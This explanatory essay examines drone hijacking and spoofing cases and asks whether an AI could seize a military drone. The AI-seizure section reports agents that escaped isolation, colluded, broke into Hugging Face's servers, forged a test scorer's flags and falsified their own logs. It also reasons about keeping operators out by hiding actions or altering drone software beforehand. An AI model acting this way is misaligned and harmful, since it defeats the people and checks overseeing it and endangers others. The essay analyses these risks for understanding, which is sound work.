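In January 2026, a drone on a snow-covered range at Karlskoga in Sweden chose a target and bombed it. The drone was part of ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition), a programme by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors to develop a cheap weapon that can circle while it searches. Scaleout Systems, a company in Uppsala, supplied the AI.

According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone's software identified and located several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. The drone then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission and its limits, including a map, and one of them pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by to take over but never did. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took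 about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

The drone stayed connected throughout the test, although the mission did not need a connection. The test therefore showed that the software could finish the job by itself while a reserve pilot could still have stopped it. It did not show what would happen if the pilot wanted to intervene and the link was down, which is the situation the software is meant for. Under heavy jamming, the pilot would be unable to intervene and would probably have no video from the drone.

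Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the technology in more detail, based on a demonstration at Karlskoga that Tom's Hardware treats as a separate test. The drone gives each object it detects a weighted score and pursues the one with the highest. If it loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again. If an object with a higher score comes into view, the drone can switch targets without the operator's approval, so it may not attack the target the operator last saw on the screen. The drone sends its findings whenever a radio link is available and stores them when it is not. Scaleout does not describe a recall order, or how the drone would respond to one during an attack.

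The test's importance is easy to overstate. Most of the technical detail comes from Scaleout, which has a product to sell, and TechRadar notes that BAE Systems Bofors left the strike out of its own release about the event. Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* calls ALMA a concept, and Tom's Hardware reports no official NATO order for it. The weapon tested was also not the first to choose a target. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. But the Swedish software had a harder task, because it had to recognise a parked vehicle from its appearance, while Harpy can follow a radar's signal.

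Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian government adviser now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said in a webinar covered by Defense Daily that technology for letting drones operate with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise. One successful attack on a prepared range does not contradict her, because soldiers need a drone that can recognise the right vehicle in smoke, under camouflage and among civilian traffic. Scaleout acknowledges that camouflage and unfamiliar kinds of target make its software less accurate over time, and its remedy is to keep sending the drones updated models.

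## Drones deceived and hijacked in real conflicts

Jamming cuts off the operator's control of a drone without giving control to anyone else. To do more, an outsider must read the drone's transmissions or get it to accept false signals. News reports call nearly all of this "hacking" or "hijacking", whether the outsider watched the drone's camera feed or landed the aircraft on a runway they chose. Sorting intrusions into four levels, by how much control the outsider gains, makes the claims easier to compare.

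| What the outsider does | What the outsider gains | What the operator still has |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the drone's video | Knowledge of what the drone is watching | Full control |
| Misleads its navigation | Influence over where it goes | Command of the drone if the link works, but a false position on the map |
| Sends it false commands | The effect of those particular commands | Anything from nearly full control to nothing, depending on the command |
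| Flies it at will | Steering, reports good enough to steer by, and perhaps the weapons | Nothing, until the outsider is shut out |

The ladder measures control, not harm. *Hacking Drones* (Wesson and Humphreys, 2013) describes an accident in South Korea in May 2012, when a 150-kilogram helicopter drone crashed into its own ground station, killing an engineer and wounding two operators. North Korean jamming of satellite navigation most likely set off the events that led to the crash, and the operators then made mistakes. The outcome was worse than in most of the cases below, even though it did not require anyone in North Korea to control the aircraft.

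### Seeing the drone's video

In 2009, American officials learned that Iran-backed Shiite militants in Iraq had been using cheap, off-the-shelf software to download unencrypted live video from Predator drones. Laptops taken from the militants held days' worth of footage. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, the US military had reportedly known about this weakness since the Bosnia campaign of the mid-1990s. Officials then acknowledged the weakness and said they were working to encrypt all of the video in Iraq, Pakistan and Afghanistan.

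The evidence for this case is unusually good because the victim admitted the interception and had the laptops. The militants could have learned which house or road a Predator was watching, but they couldn't move the aircraft. The operator had no way to notice them, because someone who only receives a signal sends nothing to the drone and changes nothing on the operator's screen.

People still describe this kind of eavesdropping as taking control of a drone. In July 2026 the Russian site News.ru reported that a Russian drone operator had got into the control system of a Ukrainian drone in real time. Its source, Alexander Sladkov, a war correspondent attached to a Russian volunteer corps, said that a young soldier could "transfer" himself into an enemy quadcopter. Sladkov said the soldier saw everything the approaching drone's camera showed, but did not mention him steering it. The story has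 no independent confirmation. If it is true, the soldier intercepted the drone's video, as in the Predator case.

### Malware at a drone base

In October 2011, Wired reported that a virus had infected the ground control stations for Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada and was recording every key the pilots pressed. *U.S. Drones Have a Computer Virus* (Schneier, 2011) quotes one of Wired's sources as saying, "We keep wiping it off, and it keeps coming back." The source thought the virus was harmless but wasn't sure.

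The Air Force corrected the story a few days later. According to Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011), its cyber specialists had detected the malware on 15 September on portable hard drives that crews used to transfer information between systems. It was a common program that steals login details, not one that records keystrokes, and it could not transmit data or video or corrupt files. The infected computers supported drone missions from the ground but were separate from the system that pilots use to fly the drones. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2011) adds that the program targeted passwords for online games.

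General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, gave a similar account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Treating a Virus*. He said the virus had come "from the wild", probably when somebody changed a hard drive by hand.

If Wired's account was right, the intruder had only a low level of access, recording the pilot's keystrokes but not seeing the drone's camera feed. By the Air Force's account, nobody had broken into a drone. The two accounts also differ on how easily the malware was removed. The Air Force said its tools caught it as soon as it appeared, which is hard to reconcile with Wired's report that it kept coming back. Nobody outside the Air Force could inspect the machines to find out which account was right.

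The incident still matters because the malware got onto an isolated system, as a critic named Unger points out in eWeek's *Air Force Claims Drone Malware Was 'Nuisance' Rather Than Serious Threat*. People carried it in, so it didn't need a radio or a network connection. A program written to steal a drone crew's credentials, rather than a gamer's, could in principle get in the same way.

### The captured Sentinel

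The most famous claim of a drone hijacking concerns the RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone. US officials lost contact with one on 29 November 2011, according to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011). In early December, Iran announced that it had the aircraft and showed it almost intact on television. Iran's official press agency claimed that Iran had hacked into the drone's navigation system and brought it down.

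An Iranian engineer who said he was working on the captured drone gave The Christian Science Monitor a fuller account. He said Iranian specialists jammed the command link, which left the aircraft flying on autopilot. They then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. He said they did this "without having to crack the remote-control signals and communications".

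So even if his account is entirely true, the Sentinel belongs on the rung for misled navigation, because it carried out its own lost-link behaviour in the wrong place and nobody sent it an order to land in Iran. Iranian lawmakers said in the same weeks that they were in the final steps of breaking the aircraft's secret code, which suggests that nobody had broken it when the aircraft came down.

American specialists doubted even this much. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, Iran would have had to find the aircraft, jam an encrypted navigation signal at high altitude, and replace it with a false signal that the onboard systems would accept. Dennis Gormley, an expert on unmanned aircraft at the University of Pittsburgh, thought Iran's air defences could not have detected a stealth drone. John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a research group,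 pointed out that the satellite signals the drone used were encrypted. Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general, called the claim of beating that encryption "just Buck Rogers stuff". Some American aeronautical engineers have also argued that the RQ-170 navigates mainly with an inertial system, which works out position from the aircraft's own motion and needs no outside signal that could be faked.

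Each of these objections has a possible answer. Radar may miss a stealth drone, but the drone still transmits signals, and the website AviationIntel suggested that a Russian system recently delivered to Iran could have picked them up. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought that the encryption itself would be hard to beat, but that Iran, with Russian help, might have found a flaw in how the drone's control systems used it. A leaked Air Force report from April 2011 also described weaknesses in military satellite navigation. These points suggest that the operation might have been possible, but they are not evidence that Iran carried it out.

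The aircraft's condition doesn't settle the question. Banners hid its undercarriage when it appeared on television. The engineer said it damaged its belly on touching down because the landing site was a few metres higher or lower than the real base, but a drone that lost power and glided into the desert would have suffered the same damage.

The American explanation also has gaps. A senior official told Fox News that Iran's claim was "ludicrous", and officials blamed a malfunction. But Fox News also reported that a ten-week CIA review concluded only that one of the drone's three main data streams had probably begun sending bad information to its operator in the United States. The investigators asked whether the operator had then landed the drone in Iran by mistake. According to Iran Times, they could not reproduce the fault.

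That possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the operator keeps full control and lands the aircraft while mistaken about which country it is over. It also doesn't rule out Iranian involvement, since bad data from a broken part and bad data from an Iranian transmitter could look the same at the control station. Officials said there was no evidence of a hack, but Government Executive similarly points out that it was not clear how they would know.

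### The Texas demonstration

The Sentinel affair left open whether false satellite signals could take over any drone in flight. Engineers at the University of Texas at Austin answered that question for a civilian drone. On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, they brought their self-built spoofing device to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was their own Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone about five feet long, similar to those police forces use.

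*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that the drone was hovering about 60 feet (18 metres) above the sand, some 620 metres from the transmitter. False signals then made its satellite receiver wrongly indicate that it was rising, and the autopilot compensated by dropping the drone towards the ground.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the operator has told the drone to hold a height *h*, and false signals make its navigation software overestimate the height by an error *e*. The autopilot keeps the calculated height at *h*, so

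real height = *h* − *e*

With *h* at 18 metres, an error of 10 metres leaves the drone 8 metres up, and an error of 18 metres puts it on the ground. The same subtraction applies to movement in any direction. The real test was less direct, because the Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter, but its software also used the vertical speed from the satellite receiver, and that was enough to bring it down.

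The outsider controls the error *e*, but the operator still controls *h*. If the operator orders the drone to climb 5 metres, it climbs 5 metres, but from the wrong height. To bring the drone to a particular spot, the outsider must know where it is really flying and where it is trying to go, and keep adjusting *e* as both change. Shepard and colleagues achieved only short-term control in three dimensions. They concluded that a spoofer can easily make a drone crash but will struggle to steer it precisely.

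A safety pilot prevented a crash by taking manual control and flying the drone by eye, which was possible because the false signals had not affected the command link. His override worked because he could see the drone falling. An operator on another continent, looking at a map that showed the drone hovering steadily, might have had no reason to intervene.

The test's conditions favoured the attackers. The drone used civil GPS, the open satellite signal that phones also use, whereas military drones can use an encrypted version that Shepard and colleagues call incredibly difficult to spoof. They therefore considered Iran's claims highly questionable, but noted a conjecture that the Sentinel might have been programmed to fall back on civil signals when it lost the military ones. The team tested the Hornet Mini as its maker sold it, and Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University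 Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the result as a takeover of an unprotected drone in ideal conditions. The equipment was also beyond the reach of an ordinary hacker. The team estimated that more than a hundred university researchers around the world could build a comparable device from scratch, given a year of dedicated work.

Two years later, the group developed the theory further in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014). The paper defines a drone as captured when the spoofer can eventually dictate the position and speed its navigation system calculates. Capture in this sense is narrower than the word suggests, because the spoofer controls the drone's estimate of where it is and must still use that estimate to move the aircraft. In the group's analysis and simulations, a captured drone could end up far from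 its flight plan without setting off any alarm, even if it also carried other navigation sensors. In the field, they managed only "rudimentary control" of a small helicopter drone, which crashed after its navigation errors grew until it could not recover.

Researchers have since tried to improve on earlier attempts, using ordinary commercial drones. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* tested DJI and Autel models in a closed chamber to find out what it would take to control a drone's movements completely using only false satellite signals. One of the study's main subjects was still the difficulty of doing this without crashing the drone.

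### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic

In the spring of 2026, drones went astray on a much larger scale than in the Texas experiment. Ukraine was launching long-range drones almost daily at oil installations near St. Petersburg, and some came down in NATO countries. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) lists the main incidents. A drone came down in Lithuania on 23 March. Two days later, one hit a smokestack at the Auvere power plant in Estonia and another landed in Latvia. Two more reached south-eastern Finland on 29 March. On 7 May, two entered Latvia, where one struck an empty oil tank at Rezekne, nearly 50 kilometres from the Russian border. Latvia's defence minister resigned over the failure to stop them, and the prime minister resigned three days later.

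A Romanian F-16 on NATO duty shot down a Ukrainian strike drone over Estonia on 19 May, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says*. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reports that a French jet shot down another drone over Latvia on 8 June.

Few people dispute that Russian interference pushed drones off course. Ukraine gave that explanation when it apologised to Finland, and Latvia blamed Russian electronic warfare for the June incident. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in Britain, has watched false signals appear in live data from the Estonian–Russian border, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax's summary of a British newspaper article. The signals give the drones a false position deeper inside Russia, so they correct their course to the west. This is the error *e* from White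 Sands, but pointing east instead of up. Some of the signals also carry a date that is wrong by years or decades, which can make a drone's software freeze or restart.

Russian pro-war channels offer another explanation, that the Baltic states and Finland secretly let Ukraine use their airspace. Meduza found no independent confirmation of this, and Latvia has denied it.

The main dispute is whether Russia diverts the drones intentionally. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had deliberately diverted the drones that reached Latvia, and Estonia's foreign minister accused Russia of "directing" Ukrainian drones into NATO territory. Keir Giles of Chatham House argued that Russia has no reason to stop, since the incidents have no downside for it. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung interprets the incidents as a side effect of jamming and spoofing, which Russia relies on heavily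 because it has too few conventional air defences to cope with the attacks. Only a small number of the hundreds of drones sent towards north-western Russia have strayed.

A false position to the east is enough to push drones roughly westward, so Russia could do this on purpose, or while protecting an oil terminal without caring where the drones went. Steering them to the power plant or the oil tank would take the fine control that the Texas team could not achieve over a helicopter in plain view. The technical evidence therefore supports "diverted" well, but it supports "directed" only if that means pushed in a general direction.

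### False commands

A further step is to get a drone to accept an order. The clearest account comes from Secret, the Ukrainian electronic warfare officer whose unit also jams Russian drones until they run out of fuel. He told The Kyiv Independent that his soldiers sometimes send a drone false commands "while pretending to be the original operator". For a time, they could command a drone to reconnect. It dropped its link to the Russian operator, failed to establish a new one, and fell to the ground.

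This answers one of the questions that the robot Yeti raised. An outsider who gets a drone to accept one false order does not automatically gain control of the rest of the machine. Secret's unit could make the drone disconnect from its operator, but he does not claim that his soldiers could then steer it, use its camera or set off its warhead. The episode is barely a hijacking in the strict sense, because the outsider's order that the drone carried out only stopped it.

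The evidence is the word of one officer, whom the newspaper identifies only by his call sign. But his claim is modest, and he volunteers that the method worked only for a while, so he seems less likely to be boasting. Wreckage would be little help in checking his claim, because a drone brought down by a false command can look much like one brought down by ordinary jamming.

### Why outsiders rarely get to fly the drone

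In Forces News' *New electronic warfare arms race to hijack enemy drones*, Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, said that taking over a military drone and flying it would be "fiendishly challenging", but that some countries may already be able to do it.

Much of the difficulty comes from a lack of encryption or authentication, two protections that people often confuse. Encryption scrambles a message so that outsiders can't read it, while authentication lets the receiver check who sent it. The Predator video of 2009 lacked encryption, so anyone with the right software could watch. Civil GPS lacks authentication, so a receiver has no sure way to tell a satellite's signal from one sent by a transmitter on the ground. The GPS signal has to be open because billions of devices that have never been in contact with its owners depend on it.

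A command link connects only a few stations to one aircraft, so its designers can be much stricter. In the usual textbook scheme, the control station and the drone share a secret key. For every order, the station calculates a short code, called a tag:

tag = F(key, order, counter)

The ground station calculates a tag for each order and sends the two together. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the order if its own result is different. A counter that goes up with each order prevents an outsider from recording a genuine command and playing it back later. A 128-bit tag has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and someone trying a billion a second would need around 10²² years to try them all. Wesson and Humphreys worry a great deal about satellite navigation, but they think secure protocols like this should be enough to keep impostors off a command link, although the protocols can't stop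 anyone from jamming it.

An outsider therefore looks for a way around the mathematics, such as a stolen key, a mistake in the checking software, or a cheap drone whose makers left out the check. Secret's unit presumably found a software mistake or a missing check, since a drone that authenticated commands properly would have ignored the one it sent.

Even then, according to Withington, a hijacker must obtain the drone's code, which is extremely complex, then work out what to do with it and make sure the drone behaves as intended. Manufacturers keep that code to themselves, and even companies that make hobby drones may have their own code and security measures, so knowing one model may be of little help in hijacking another.

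The hijacker also needs to see how the drone responds. Someone who can forge commands but can't read the drone's encrypted video and instrument data won't know what those commands do, unless the drone is close enough to follow by eye or radar. To fly the drone at will, a distant hijacker must usually defeat the protection on both the commands and the data the drone sends back.

A successful hijacking tends to reveal the method used. Once the drone's owner realises what has happened, engineers write a patch, and the hijacker has to start again. Withington says each opening lasts only a short time, though he expects AI to speed up the search for new ones. Secret's unit has had the same experience with Russian drones. Even after a patch, the captors keep what they learned from the captured drone. The Iranian engineer said his colleagues had learned from simpler American drones that came down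 earlier.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

Withington also warns that little is publicly known about hijacking, because the countries capable of it don't want to discuss it. Describing a method would help the victim fix the flaw, and victims don't want to reveal a weakness by admitting the loss. The US Air Force normally says nothing about malware on its networks, so that intruders don't learn how well they did. StrategyPage blames that silence for the rumours of 2011, which the Air Force ended only by declassifying some details.

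The public record of hijackings is therefore probably incomplete. It may also be skewed toward intruders with poor access, because those with good access would lose it by boasting. Raduege used this argument against Iran's claim: "If you had that kind of capability you would not want to reveal it." The suspicion is reasonable, but by the same logic every announced hijacking must be false. It also fits the Sentinel case poorly, because although Iran's government announced a success, the details came from an engineer who, according to the Monitor, did not at first know that the newspaper would publish them.

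The lack of a known case is not evidence that one happened in secret. Withington calls the Sentinel a "tantalising clue" that hijacking has been used, but it is little more than a clue because, according to the only detailed account, nobody broke into the command link.

Secrecy hides less about the lesser kinds of interference. The US government confirmed that militants had watched its video, the Texas team published its test of misled navigation, and several governments have reported stray drones over the Baltic. Iran's claim is the only evidence that false satellite signals have overcome a military drone that relies on encrypted ones. The evidence for false commands is Secret's account, which is plausible but hard to check. No public evidence in any of these cases shows an outsider flying a military drone at will, and nobody involved claims to have fired one's weapons. David Aitel, the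 head of a cybersecurity company, told the Monitor in 2011 that an armed drone turned on friendly troops or an embassy would be the "nightmare scenario". Such an attack would also be much harder to keep secret than a drone's failure to return.

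## Whether a distant AI could seize a drone

An AI trying to fly somebody else's drone would face the same encryption, authentication and unfamiliar code that stop human hijackers. It could work on these obstacles faster than people can, with hundreds of copies running at once. A news search in late 2026 found no documented case of an AI seizing a military drone. The closest match, *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023), covers a thought experiment that involved no real aircraft and no outside hijacker.

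A drone can't detect whether a person or an AI composed the order it receives, so an AI could in principle have caused one of the unexplained losses. No public evidence suggests that this has happened.

The argument that it could happen has five premises:

1. An AI system can break into defended computer networks.
2. An intruder can reach military drones from such networks.
3. The AI could then issue orders that a drone accepts.
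4. It could keep the operator out for long enough to matter.
5. It would do so, because of its own aims or because a person told it to.

All five must hold. If *p*₁ is the chance that the first one does, and each later *p* is the chance that the next one holds given those before it, then

chance of a seizure = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

Most of the striking news of 2026 concerns *p*₁. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p*₁ rose from 0.1 to 1 and the other four probabilities multiplied to 1 in 1,000. The danger would be ten times greater, but still only 1 in 1,000.

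An AI can also retry easily, but its attempts to seize a drone are not independent. If the drone's authentication check is sound, repeated attempts will not weaken it. If the attempts were independent and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, 1,000 of them would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

### Breaking into networks

The best evidence on the first premise comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and directs models to attack them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, in which taking over a company's network requires 32 steps, or about 20 hours of human work. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing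 22 steps on average. The network was weakly defended, AISI had given the model a way in, and nobody was watching for intruders.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on the technology that runs industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models were ahead of that trend.

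AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs cost a median of $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve the network, which had taken five months to design, build and secure.

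AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. Because of a setup error, the models also started further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details, and there was no security team to respond. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today" or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

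Zero Energy was hard to enter but unguarded, whereas a military drone network would probably be both hard to enter and guarded. AI models seem to be improving faster at breaking in than at going unnoticed. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on real, current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none at the hardest level and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On separate evasion tasks, which broadly involve getting past defences unnoticed, it scored 52 per cent and its predecessor scored 51.

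In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company without anyone telling them to. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's records. On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym, each supposedly isolated from the rest. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, and many of those agents looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its servers on 11 July.

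METR (2026), the research organisation where two of the three investigators work, concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were seeking clues in records of other ExploitGym runs and were not trying to damage the company.

The incident is better evidence than a simulation because nobody built Hugging Face's servers to be broken into. But the attack took hundreds of agents several days, and they had a lucky start when one of them found working login details left exposed on the internet.

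The first premise is therefore true of many ordinary networks, including some well-secured ones. Nobody has publicly shown that it is true of a military network with alert defenders.

### From a network to a drone

None of the networks in these tests is known to have controlled a drone. To get from an office network to an aircraft, an intruder needs a connection between them or a person who carries something across. At Creech in 2011, people carried malware in on portable drives, but by the Air Force's account it never reached the system that pilots used to fly the drones.

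The US Army wants AI that can work behind such barriers. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army project to develop agents that attack adversaries' computers. On the project's web page, the Army asks for agents that can operate in air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. It isn't publicly known whether the project has produced a working tool.

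Software updates may offer an easier route, because even a drone that never connects to the internet needs software from outside. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how advanced AI changes the risks to power, water and other critical infrastructure, warns that tampering with an AI system's supply chain can expose many otherwise independent organisations to the same flaw. That supply chain includes the system's data, its models and the channels that deliver its updates. The example drone on its coastal patrol gets new mission software from its manufacturer every few weeks. An AI that targeted the manufacturer would be attacking a company's network, which is much closer to what AISI tested than an aircraft is.

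A single weakness can expose many robots. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool to examine three consumer robots. One of them, a lawnmower, had the same login details as every other machine in the manufacturer's fleet. Through the manufacturer's server, the researchers found 267 connected lawnmowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

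A military designer can prevent this failure by giving each aircraft its own keys. But aircraft that all take their software from one server still share a weakness.

A robot can also endanger the network it connects to. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) ran an AI agent on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The agent mapped the manufacturer's cloud servers and prepared an attack on them. Withington expects a similar problem as armed forces connect more of their vehicles. He told Forces News that they will need "eye watering levels of cyber security" so that a hacked drone doesn't give access to the other machines it communicates with.

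There is little public evidence for or against the second premise. Militaries don't publish plans of their networks, and the robots that researchers can buy and take apart don't carry missiles.

### Getting an order accepted

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave their AI tool only each robot's product name. People guided the tool and stepped in for safety when tests extended to the manufacturers' servers. It helped find 38 vulnerabilities: 9 in the lawnmower, 12 in a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and 17 in a window-cleaning robot. The window cleaner had no authentication check for the tool to defeat, and it carried out 16 different commands from a stranger, including some that drove its motors.

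The first two authors work for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, and the paper presents its results in a favorable light. Its summary says that finding these flaws would once have taken months, but its own comparison gives about 7 hours for the AI tool and an estimated 33 for human experts. Neither figure comes from a controlled measurement. A separate human-led team examined the exoskeleton in about 5 hours and got similar results. The authors acknowledge that three products can't represent the whole consumer market, and they did not establish whether an attacker could keep control for long.

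A window cleaner is also a poor proxy for a Reaper, whose owner has far more reason to pay for authentication. The study is more relevant to cheap drones built from commercial parts, especially if their makers left authentication out.

Speed would barely help an AI get past a sound authentication check. Trying every possible 128-bit tag at a million billion per second would take about 10¹⁶ years, several hundred thousand times the age of the universe.

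However, the agents in the Hugging Face incident got past a code of this general type. ExploitGym used one to generate the "flags" that agents had to capture as proof of success. According to Wijk and colleagues, within hours of setting up their message board the agents had worked out, by reverse-engineering, how the test produced its flags and could produce the right one for any of their tasks. A code like this protects a system only while its key stays secret. In the textbook scheme, the drone carries a copy of its key, so an enemy who captures the drone may get the key unless the drone erases it first.

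Withington thinks AI could make the most difference in this kind of work. He pointed to the hours people need to crack a sophisticated system's code, and suggested that AI could speed this up enough to make hijacking useful on a battlefield. He was making a forecast and cited no case of it happening.

Defenders can use the same models. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several of them to search a test version of their own research platform for faults. They found and fixed several real ones, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. A drone hijacker would look for the same kind of flaw. A drone's manufacturer also has the source code and can search it before the aircraft flies, but this only helps if the manufacturer wants to know about faults. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to report their findings to the exoskeleton's maker, the company replied that it was not accepting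 vulnerability reports.

An outsider can avoid the authentication check by getting the operator to send the order. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity grid whose staff use an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with the documents the assistant draws on, so it recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts. In the drone's case, a corrupted planning tool could recommend the wrong boat as a target, and the operator's approval would carry a valid tag. The operator would believe the order was right, so the attacker wouldn't have to lock anyone out. The scenario is hypothetical, but it becomes more relevant as armed forces adopt such tools. Help Net Security reports that a Pentagon project called Agent Network is developing AI agents to support decisions at every stage from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

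### Keeping the operator out

Suppose an AI on another continent has taken over the example drone's control station and is flying the aircraft by satellite. However fast it computes, it faces the same satellite delay as the operator did, plus the time signals take to travel between its own computers and the station. It also needs the drone's video and instrument readings to tell what its commands have done.

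The drone's owner can therefore end the AI's control by cutting the link. The owner might disconnect the station, ask the satellite company to close the channel, or even jam the drone. The aircraft then switches to its lost-link behaviour, and neither the AI nor the operator can steer it.

The AI succeeds only if it finishes in time:

time needed to do harm < time the owner takes to notice + time the owner takes to cut the link

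A live seizure is most dangerous when the drone is armed and already close to a valuable target. Suppose an AI seizes a drone 60 kilometres from a port and wants to crash it there. At 300 kilometres an hour, the flight takes 12 minutes. If the operator notices after 2 minutes and the owner needs another 5 to cut the link, the drone is still 25 kilometres from the port when the AI loses control. But if the port is already within range of the drone's missiles and the AI can fire them, the attack may take less than a minute.

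An organisation that has not prepared for this will probably respond too slowly. In July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers from one of its own cyber tests and, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That is quick for an office network, but the example drone could fly 300 kilometres in that time.

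An intruder can gain time by hiding what it is doing. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident learned to make their own records show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications of this kind in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. A similar trick at a control station could make the operator slower to notice a seizure.

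An AI that can get into a drone's software has little reason to wait until the drone is flying. It could change the software or the stored orders weeks earlier, perhaps on every drone of that type.

| | Steering one drone live | Altering many drones beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI needs during the flight | A link that works in both directions | Nothing |
| How it responds to surprises | It can change its plan as it watches | The drone can do only what the altered software allows |
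| How many drones it affects | One for each link it controls | Every drone that takes the altered software |
| What happens if the owner cuts the link | The AI loses control | The drone carries on, and the operator can't recall it |
| When the owner can catch it | During the flight | From the moment of the change |

An AI has one advantage over a human gang in steering stolen drones live. The gang needs a pilot for each drone, while the AI can run more copies of itself, much as OpenAI launched thousands of its agents. But each copy still needs its own link to a drone, and the owner can cut any of those links.

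Altering drones beforehand used to be of limited use to an attacker, because a drone without a link could do little more than fly a fixed route or crash. Onboard target selection, of the kind TechRadar describes in the Swedish test, weakens that limit. A drone that can use it to finish its mission under jamming could, if corrupted, use it to carry out an attacker's mission without a link.

The remaining drawback is the wait between altering the software and making use of the change. The altered software has to pass every inspection in that time, and the owner may replace it with a clean version without knowing anything was wrong. The attacker must also predict what the drone will encounter, because a plan that depends on the drone being near a certain ship on a certain day fails if the patrol schedule changes.

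With ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army would also prepare its attacks ahead of time. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed the plans from documents that the Army had circulated to contractors. According to Help Net Security's summary, Army operators would set the agents' triggers in advance, and the agents would copy themselves onto other machines, contact the Army as little as possible, and erase themselves afterwards. The documents define neutralising a target as disabling it or deleting it from the system. They don't mention taking it over, which an army has little need to do if it can keep an enemy's drones on the ground.

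An AI would be harder to stop if it finished its work before the drone took off than if it steered the drone from moment to moment, as hostile AIs usually do in fiction.

### Who would want it done

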